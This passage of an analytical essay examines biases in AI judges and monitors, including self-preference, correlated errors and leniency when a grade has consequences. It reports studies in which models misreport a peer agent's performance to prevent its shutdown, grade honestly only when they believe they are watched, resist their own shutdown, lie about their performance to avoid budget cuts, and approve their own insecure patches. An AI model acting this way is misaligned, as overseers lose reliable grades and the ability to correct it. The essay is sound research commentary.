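Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, want to use competition without relying on reputation alone. Both had positions at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They argue that governments lack the speed, money and technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that an industry that regulates itself isn't politically accountable.

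Under their proposal, the government sets the results that regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy services from one of these regulators, which compete for clients. In the paper's example of commercial drones, a government might set a maximum accident rate and let each regulator decide how to test the software that flies the drones. The government supervises the regulators and can act against one whose clients miss the target.

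Under this arrangement, the company still chooses and pays its overseer. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the risk of capture and collusion, and treat credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis as a warning about private oversight in complex, global markets. Those agencies also had an official role and were paid by the companies they graded. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar warning from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but find more hopeful lessons in private certification of medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators for legal services.

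When private regulators compete for clients, the main safeguard is that the government judges them by results. If it can measure those results quickly, a regulator that attracts clients by being lenient risks losing its licence, and competition should favour cheaper or better ways of meeting the target. If it can't, companies have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient regulator. Officials can count drone crashes every month, but they may have no similar way to measure rare failures that appear years after a model's release.

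## The view that AI graders make errors but have no interests

On the third view of AI grading, a language model can be inaccurate but can't have a conflict of interest, because it has no salary to protect and usually no memory of a grade once the conversation ends. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light has no motive for the error, and changing who paid for it wouldn't help. Its owner should measure the error with a known weight and correct for it from then on.

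The same procedure should work for a judge. Suppose each grade is the sum of the answer's true quality, a systematic error and random noise. A developer has the judge grade a few hundred answers of known quality, averages the differences between the grades and the known quality to estimate the systematic error, and subtracts that estimate from later grades. If the error varies with the kind of answer or the model that wrote it, the developer estimates it separately for each. The view allows errors to be large and to change with training, since the developer can measure the judge again afterwards. It rules out only errors that depend on how the grade will affect the judge.

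Self-preference bias is a difficult case for this view because the judge's errors favor its own work. If even this bias turned out to be ordinary error, there would be much less reason to think AI graders have interests.

### A judge that prefers itself may be right

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. The models saw every pair in both orders because order alone can change the choice. When the order was switched, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

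One check on the results doesn't rely on human opinion. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both compare the same two summaries, one written by GPT-4 and the other by GPT-3.5. If they apply the same standard, GPT-4's confidence that its own summary is better and GPT-3.5's confidence that its own is better should add up to 1. The total was above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries.

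GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models that recognised it better also preferred it more strongly. The researchers used "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, and they didn't treat the correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference.

Summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own may have written the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead tested self-preference on maths, multiple-choice and programming problems, where they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers to a maths problem was correct and the judge chose its own, the strongest Qwen and Llama judges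 were right about 97% and 95% of the time.

The same judges did badly when their own answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the figure was 73%. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models make fewer mistakes but, when they are wrong, tend to choose their own answer more often.

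### The substitute-answer test

The 86% figure does not by itself show that authorship matters, because a judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to solve it. It may be guessing between the two answers or repeating the reasoning that led to its error. An experimenter also needs to know how the judge treats another author's wrong answer to the same problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues ran that comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that one. Any self-preference should appear as a difference between the two probabilities. They tested 37,448 pairs of answers,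 using 16 models and the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen.

On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Roytburg and colleagues attributed that share to the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no bias or a bias against the judge's own work. The results varied widely between judges.

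| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 33% | 38% | −5 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, everyday instructions | 38% | 33% | +5 | 2,261 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54% | 34% | +20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 | 104 |

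The votes are average probabilities, so they don't match Chen's count of final verdicts. The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. GPT-4 was much more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

The 89.6% reduction is a plain average over combinations of judge and task. In some combinations, the bias fell by more than 100% because the judge ended up marking itself down. Capping those at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the main finding holds. I would be more careful about applying it to the judges in use today, because many of the models tested were small, and the remaining bias was mostly in the larger ones and in the Qwen2.5 family. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant preference for themselves. Large models also make few mistakes, so the evidence on them comes from few questions.

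One inferior answer can also be worse than another. Roytburg and colleagues tried using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only substitutes from models of similar ability. Both versions gave similar but noisier results. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier work overstated it and often attributed it to the wrong models.

### Bias that survives tighter controls

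Other work from 2026 still finds self-preference after trying to remove differences in quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each output. Twelve models graded one another's work. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each question was whether a program passed a particular test, which Pombal and colleagues could check by running the program. They counted how often a judge marked a failed test as passed.

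GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to 1, meaning no bias, for several other judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its error rate on other models' programs, the baseline for its ratio, was probably very low. On simpler tasks, such as checking that a reply contains no commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a significant bias.

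Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's bugs were just harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges graded them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But this grouping measures difficulty for judges in general, not for GPT-5 in particular. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program is likely to misread it again when judging, and would then also pass another model's program with the same fault. The comparison programs include failures on problems GPT-5 could solve, where it would easily see the bug. The ratio of 20 is therefore compatible with Roytburg's explanation, and the substitute-answer test could show how much of the ratio is due to self-preference.

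The error can affect rankings, whatever its cause. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher. These figures are less certain than the programming results because the reference for comparison was a majority vote of five other judges.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and two other models scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty models then judged between 1,000 and 1,400 equal pairs that included its own answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and its vote counted only if it chose the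 same answer both times. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues measured how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Overall, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three showed no clear bias. If AI judges had a general interest in their own success, it would be odd for so many to favour other models' answers.

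The equal-quality pairs are only approximately equal. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin used to define equal quality, although human experts agreed with the sorting in 80% of cases chosen to be difficult. The baseline corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its stylistic preferences, so a judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them would still count as favouring itself.

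Taste may explain much of the newest result too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

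The judges rank the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the gap, but different standards could. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would rank highly, so it should rank its own answers higher than judges with other standards do. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judges were more accurate.

Familiar wording seems to be part of this shared taste. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no judge grading its own answers. A judge from the same family gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from its own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that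 predictability causes the preference, but it is a plausible mechanism that doesn't require the judge to have a stake in the result.

Their figures also show that the wrong calculation can easily misidentify the biased judge. Qwen appears strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all when each judge's support for its own family is compared with its support for other families, but that comparison mostly measures which family writes better. Comparing how different judges treat the same family gives both Qwen and Yi a bias of 7.6 points. Some evaluators who look for this bias find little. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses leading models as both judges and test subjects, reports no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families.

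### The effect of the words "your own"

If a score changes when the material stays the same and only the label naming its author changes, neither weak ability nor familiar wording can explain the difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with material that contained no model-written text. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7.

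In 9,000 blind ratings, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 of a point. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, so the result depends partly on excluding them.

In another 4,800 ratings, the prompt described a set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, and the real author made no significant difference. Six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. When the judges rated research proposals out of 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2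 but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism.

Someone who sees a judge as an instrument can call this an error triggered by certain words, and fix it by deleting them. That seems reasonable to me, but it means accepting that an AI grade can depend on the grader's relation to the work. Real model names had a different effect in the medical study, where self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer. Perhaps a judge doesn't always connect a model name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous.

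### Similar models miss the same faults

A judge can inflate grades without any self-preference if it shares the graded model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge has no answer key, so it marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. Both are right on 55 questions. The model is right and the judge is wrong on 5, so the judge marks those correct answers wrong. Both give the same wrong answer on 15, which the judge marks correct. The judge is right on the other 25 and catches the model's mistakes. The model therefore scores 70, ten points too high. If the two had never given the same wrong answer, it would have scored 55.

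*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

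similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same, and the calculation uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Part of that reflects real ability, since good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65,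 depending on the judge. They haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without making it worse.

They also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

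Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 among ten smaller open judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation among the three leading models was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, but the three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote on the main test.

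Shared errors limit what separating graders from developers can achieve. Leading judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did. A developer that uses a rival's model as its judge removes a company tie but may keep nearly all the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

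Comparing several judges won't reveal the errors they share, so calibration also takes more work. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of examples with trusted labels, which would have to come from people or from a direct test, such as running the program.

### What the view predicts

If a grader's errors have nothing to do with its interests, telling it what a low mark will lead to should not change its marks. An essay is equally good whether a low mark leads to a note or to the retraining of the model that wrote it, so a grader told about the retraining beforehand should give the same mark, apart from random variation. People who think the stake itself matters would expect a higher mark.

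Calibration should also be enough. If a judge gives GPT-5 four points too many, the developer subtracts four points. It doesn't matter who chose the judge, who pays for it or what happens to it afterwards, as long as the developer keeps checking the error as the models change.

The second prediction depends on the first. Calibration works only if the judge makes the same errors in the test as in use. Labels such as "your own" can change those errors, but a developer can include the same labels in the calibration test. Consequences are harder to include, because calibration grades normally have none. If a judge became more lenient when its grades mattered, it could pass every calibration test and still inflate the grades that people rely on.

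## Whether AI graders go easier when a bad grade has consequences

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested the prediction that knowing the consequences of a grade won't change an AI grader's marks. In nearly all of their experiments, any consequences fall on the graded model and the grader has nothing to gain or lose, so these experiments don't directly test the effect of shared stakes.

### Telling the judge what a low score will do

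The most direct test is *Context Over Content* by Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,520 answers and had three models label each one safe or unsafe. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge graded the same unchanged answers under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgments in all.

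The prompts included 150 each from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful requests, and the 80 general questions in MT-Bench. Each prompt had four answers: a good one, a stock refusal, an openly harmful one, and a borderline one that was flawed or gave harmful information in an innocent-looking way. One borderline answer explained which household chemicals react dangerously but left out the warnings.

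The conditions differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. The neutral prompt described the judge as a helpful AI assistant. In the other three conditions, Gupta and colleagues added a notice about the evaluation. One notice said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed from service, and the third that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

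The paper's most emphasised shift came from DeepSeek-R1 on the borderline HarmBench answers. It called 33.1% of them unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when high scores led to wide deployment, a difference of about 15 answers in 150. The table gives the results for all the borderline answers to harmful requests. A negative number means the judge called fewer of them unsafe.

| Judge | Prompts | Unsafe, neutral instructions | Retraining (points) | Removal (points) | Wide deployment (points) |
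|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

On HarmBench, graders became more lenient in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.9 points. On WildGuard, the average shift was 1.3 points, and Qwen became slightly stricter. The combination that produced the 9.8-point drop on HarmBench produced a small rise on WildGuard. Only DeepSeek-V3 was more lenient in every comparison across both benchmarks.

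### How strong the evidence of leniency is

Gupta and colleagues argue that the leniency is systematic because 58 of the 72 results for harmful requests showed leniency or no change. The 72 results cover three judges, two sets of prompts, four kinds of answer and three consequences. Their detailed tables give 56 rather than 58, with 46 lenient results and 10 with no change. In the other 16, the judge became stricter. Grouping "no change" with leniency makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

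Their significance test also treats the 72 results as independent. But each judge graded a given group of answers only once under neutral instructions, and all three consequences are compared with that one run. If the judge was unusually strict on that run, all three will look lenient. Combining the three leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 lean lenient, 5 lean strict and 2 show no change. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. That figure still overstates the evidence, because the three judges read the same answers, but the lean towards leniency is probably real.

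The drop is also small, averaging 1.6 points in the detailed figures across both sets of prompts and all four kinds of answer. The paper's summary gives a drop of between 2.6 and 3.0 points, but its figures for Qwen match the results from HarmBench alone.

Some of the leniency made the judges more accurate. Qwen called 10% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe under neutral instructions and 7.3% under each of the other three instructions. Of the 46 lenient results, 21 aren't rating inflation, because they concern good answers or refusals, for which "safe" is the right verdict.

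On the MT-Bench questions, DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient towards flawed answers, by as much as 12.5 points, but stricter towards refusals. It called 55% of the refusals unsafe under neutral instructions and about 66% when low scores meant removal. The refused questions were harmless, so "unsafe" probably stood in for "bad". A judge that was simply protecting the graded model would have been more lenient towards refusals too. The DeepSeek-R1 results cover too few questions to help explain this, at most 13 of the 80 for any kind of answer.

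### The missing control

Gupta and colleagues did not check whether an irrelevant consequence, such as low-scoring answers going into a different folder, would also make the judge lenient. The neutral system prompt was one short sentence, while the others had a notice headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", a description of a safety programme or audit, and then the consequence. Any of these differences could have changed the verdicts.

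The study didn't repeat the neutral condition, so it isn't clear how much the verdicts would have varied under the same instructions. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which was run with some randomness in its output.

*JudgeSense* (2026) provides the missing comparison by testing how much rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdicts. It gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. None of the rewordings involved a consequence for a bad grade. The researchers compared how often a judge disagreed with itself across the two wordings with how often it did so when given an identical prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction passed the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance.

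In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), researchers had one judge grade 300 conversations twice, changing only the format and order in which it reported its verdict. The judge changed 24 of 299 valid verdicts (8%), in no consistent direction. If a judge randomly changed 8% of its verdicts on 150 answers, the share it called unsafe would typically move by two or three points. Many of the 72 shifts are no bigger than that. The 9.8-point drop is much larger, though verdicts on borderline answers probably change more often than most.

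Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be more lenient when a bad grade meant permanent removal than when it meant retraining, because removal is worse for the graded model. Their detailed figures show the opposite, with leniency averaging 1.3 points for removal and 2.2 for retraining. They also expected the prospect of wide deployment to make judges stricter, since a bad model would then reach millions of people, but judges became more lenient by an average of about 1.2 points. Gupta and colleagues call this the "deployment paradox" and suggest that training has made these models inclined to avoid conflict in any evaluation that seems important.

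The deployment result is less puzzling if the judge favours the graded model, because wide deployment is a reward for that model. Such a judge would be lenient in all three conditions, and so would one that reacted to any mention of an important evaluation. The weaker effect of removal fits the second explanation better, but the differences are too small to show which is right.

### Silence in the reasoning

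Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They looked for terms such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "consequence", and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this kind of bias.

A keyword search can miss a great deal. For example, a judge's remark that "a harsh verdict seems unfair to this system" would not match any of the listed phrases. It is also odd that the search found no matches at all, because the list included "production" and "permanently", which a judge might easily use in their ordinary senses when discussing drugs or weapons. The search needed testing on reasoning known to contain the listed words.

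Even if the search worked, the lack of any mention of stakes in the judges' reasoning doesn't show that stakes in particular caused the effect. Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary sensitivity to prompts shows up in the reasoning, and that this effect is different because it doesn't. Other experiments contradict this, because judges also failed to mention cues that had nothing to do with stakes. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled answers as dating from 1950 or 2025, or as written by a person or by a language model. Judges favoured the newer and human-labelled answers, and never mentioned the labels in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often changed their verdicts in response to similar cues without acknowledging them.

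### An action in the model's own turn

A judge can also become more lenient when nobody mentions a consequence. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that monitor their own work, such as a coding agent reviewing a patch (a proposed change to a program) it has just written. They varied where in the conversation the action being judged appeared.

Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates an action more favourably in its own turn of a conversation than when a user presents it in a new conversation. In the baseline condition, the user pasted an action into a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.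 Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference bias because the comparison is between two ratings of the same action, so the action's quality and style can't explain the difference in ratings.

All ten models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, showed the bias, though not in every setting.

The coding results are the easiest to check because models wrote patches for real software problems, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen working patch would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, the figure was 99%. It fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated them in a follow-up message and to 89% when it rated them in the response that contained them. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches.

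In a second coding test, the researchers planted comments in a program's files that led models to write insecure code, then kept only the patches that followed this bad advice. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own. In the same-turn version, the model could still see the planted comments when it rated its work, so they may have continued to mislead it.

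The largest changes in individual ratings came from a simulated office in which models could email confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals like this were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

### Why the position matters

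Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's code, both at baseline and when the code appeared in the assistant's previous turn. The gap between the two ratings was largest when a model rated code it had written, and it often vanished for other models' code. This suggests that the leniency isn't just the effect of a follow-up question being a gentler prompt, which should also make models lenient toward other models' code. One of the comparisons is weaker because it compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same code, which mixes the effect of authorship with differences between the two raters. The wider comparison of model pairs doesn't have this problem.

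The pattern isn't universal. The researchers also wrote 200 computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. Models rated the actions in these situations as less risky when the actions appeared in the assistant's turn, although none of the tested models had produced them.

Telling a model who wrote the code had much less effect. When the patch stayed in the user's turn and the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale. This is close to the small effect Chae and colleagues found for the words "your own selection", and far smaller than a drop from 9 to 0.

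Khullar and colleagues pointed to the same comparison of model pairs when asked whether models go easier on themselves than on others. They found very little sign of this in a new conversation but did find it in the follow-up format, which some developers use when they ask a model to confess its mistakes. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from the work that led up to the action and how much from the action appearing in the conversation twice. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect.

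Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions taken by other models, which can miss errors that depend on the grader's relation to the work. On such a set, a monitor using the follow-up format ranked code almost perfectly, and the weakness appeared only when a model rated code it had just written. A developer could still measure this error by testing the monitor on its own live output, or avoid most of it by pasting the action into a new conversation.

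Khullar and colleagues describe the result as a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. They compare it to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. Their tasks were short and simple, and they had few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful without being led into it. They also didn't vary what would happen after a bad rating, so the experiments can't show whether models respond to stakes. A model might have an implicit stake in having been right, but a model that was merely continuing a conversation in character would give the same ratings.

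### A low score that shuts down a colleague

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) used a much more vivid consequence, the shutdown of another AI agent. They placed a model in a fictional company and asked it to assess the agent, knowing that an honest assessment would lead to the shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, but models did so in several ways. The one that matters for grading is that they misreported the agent's performance.

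*Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive* describes the two scoring tasks. In the first, the model summarised a year of financial results for which the other agent was responsible, then gave a grade from A to C under the company's guidelines. The results showed steady losses, so the correct grade was C, which meant shutdown. In the second, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark. The researchers chose answers that would fall below the pass mark. The model also learned about its past dealings with the agent from a company file, the system prompt or a stored memory. This information included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

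All eight models tested protected the other agent in at least one of the ways the researchers studied, and they did so more often when it had been cooperative. Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* reports that GLM 4.7 misreported most consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most likely to refuse the task openly, which is inconvenient for an employer but doesn't record a false score. It told the user that shutting down the other agent would be unethical.

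The study's most quoted figure, a rate of up to 99%, refers to a method of protection other than inflating scores. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash used this other method to protect a trusted partner 99.7% of the time. For misreporting, Potter and colleagues subtracted a baseline rate so that ordinary marking mistakes wouldn't count as protection.

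The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence than the scores. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. In these cases, the consequence plainly factored into the grading. Gupta and colleagues found no such reasoning in their judges, perhaps because one line in a system prompt is much easier to ignore than many company documents about a colleague.

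### Objections and a replication

One objection is that the models were role-playing. A file recording how much two agents trust each other is unusual in a workplace, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may respond as if it were in a story about loyalty. Potter and colleagues list role-playing among the possible explanations, along with patterns copied from training data, an overextended idea of harm and a genuine motive to protect other models. Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team didn't know which explanation was right. Wallich, an outside researcher quoted in *AI models lie cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026), thought talk of solidarity between models was too anthropomorphic.

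Even if the model gave the false score because it was role-playing, a company that relied on that score would be just as misled. Role-playing would affect how far the result carries over to other settings, because a model that is following a story may grade honestly when the documents it sees are mundane.

Another objection concerns the prompts. Google DeepMind researchers found that the self-preserving behaviour in earlier reports depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal, and that it almost disappeared without that language. Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained nothing of the kind. That answers the specific criticism, but the peer-preservation researchers still included trust scores and shutdown thresholds, which are strong cues.

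The replication tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Across the behaviours tested, the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had updated the model. The rates measured for a particular model may therefore be out of date within months.

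As a control, the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, there was no significant difference between the two conditions. The models were about as reluctant to get a person fired, so they don't seem to have been showing loyalty to other AI systems in particular. Many human managers are similarly reluctant when they write performance reviews.

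### Stakes or wording

An experimenter can show that a grader responds to stakes only by changing what depends on the grade and keeping the rest of the prompt nearly the same. Gupta and colleagues changed the consequence and the surrounding words together. Khullar and colleagues changed only the position of the action. Potter and colleagues held the shutdown fixed and varied the relationship, so the added protection for trusted partners is a response to the relationship. The link between the inflated scores and the shutdown itself comes from the Gemini models' reasoning.

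Another way to separate a response to the stakes from sensitivity to wording is to vary the size of the stake, which may require changing only a number. In *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, models reported their own performance before a budget decision, and the researcher varied how much money they could gain or lose. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 inflated their reports more often as the amount grew, and were far more likely to lie to avoid a cut than to win an increase. Sensitivity to wording alone would not easily produce a steady rise with the amount. This was a short project by one researcher, and the models reported on themselves instead of grading someone else, but it is closer than the other experiments to a grader with a stake of its own.

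In Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by contrast, four models evaluated themselves when shutdown was a possible result. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases when the prompt mentioned no other model and in 43% when it did. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2% and 83% of cases. The model's own survival was at stake both times, but that stake alone had almost no effect. Either mentioning another model changed how the models understood the situation, or it added a further stake, the loss to the other model. Kahn reports that in the Berkeley-led study, Gemini 3 Flash did reason that its peer would "lose its partner".

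On this evidence, some models in some settings give a false score because of the consequences a true one would have. This doesn't show that graders inflate scores to serve themselves, since a judge that saved another agent from shutdown gained nothing by it. A bare statement about consequences, which is closer to what an ordinary judge's instructions might contain, has a small effect that may be mostly due to its wording.

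A developer could calibrate the judge under realistic conditions, with the consequences stated. This would detect a bias that appears whenever the judge is told the consequences, but it would miss the behaviour Kahn describes in some of the peer-preservation runs, where a model graded accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and inflated the scores when it thought they weren't.

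## What happens when the grader is trained on the grades it gives

In the experiments on retraining and shutdown, a grader could respond to a consequence only after reading about it. When a grader is trained on the grades it gives, the training algorithm changes its parameters directly, based partly on those grades, whether or not the grader knows about the training.

### From a frozen judge to a self-graded reward

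Training a model does not change the frozen judge that scores it. Early researchers kept the judge and the model separate for practical reasons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that several attempts to combine them in one network failed because the judge, called a reward model, had at most 60,000 samples to learn from, while the model it scored had 2 million training episodes.

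People or training can exploit a judge's mistakes even when the judge is frozen. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed this without training any model. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. When Zhou kept the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

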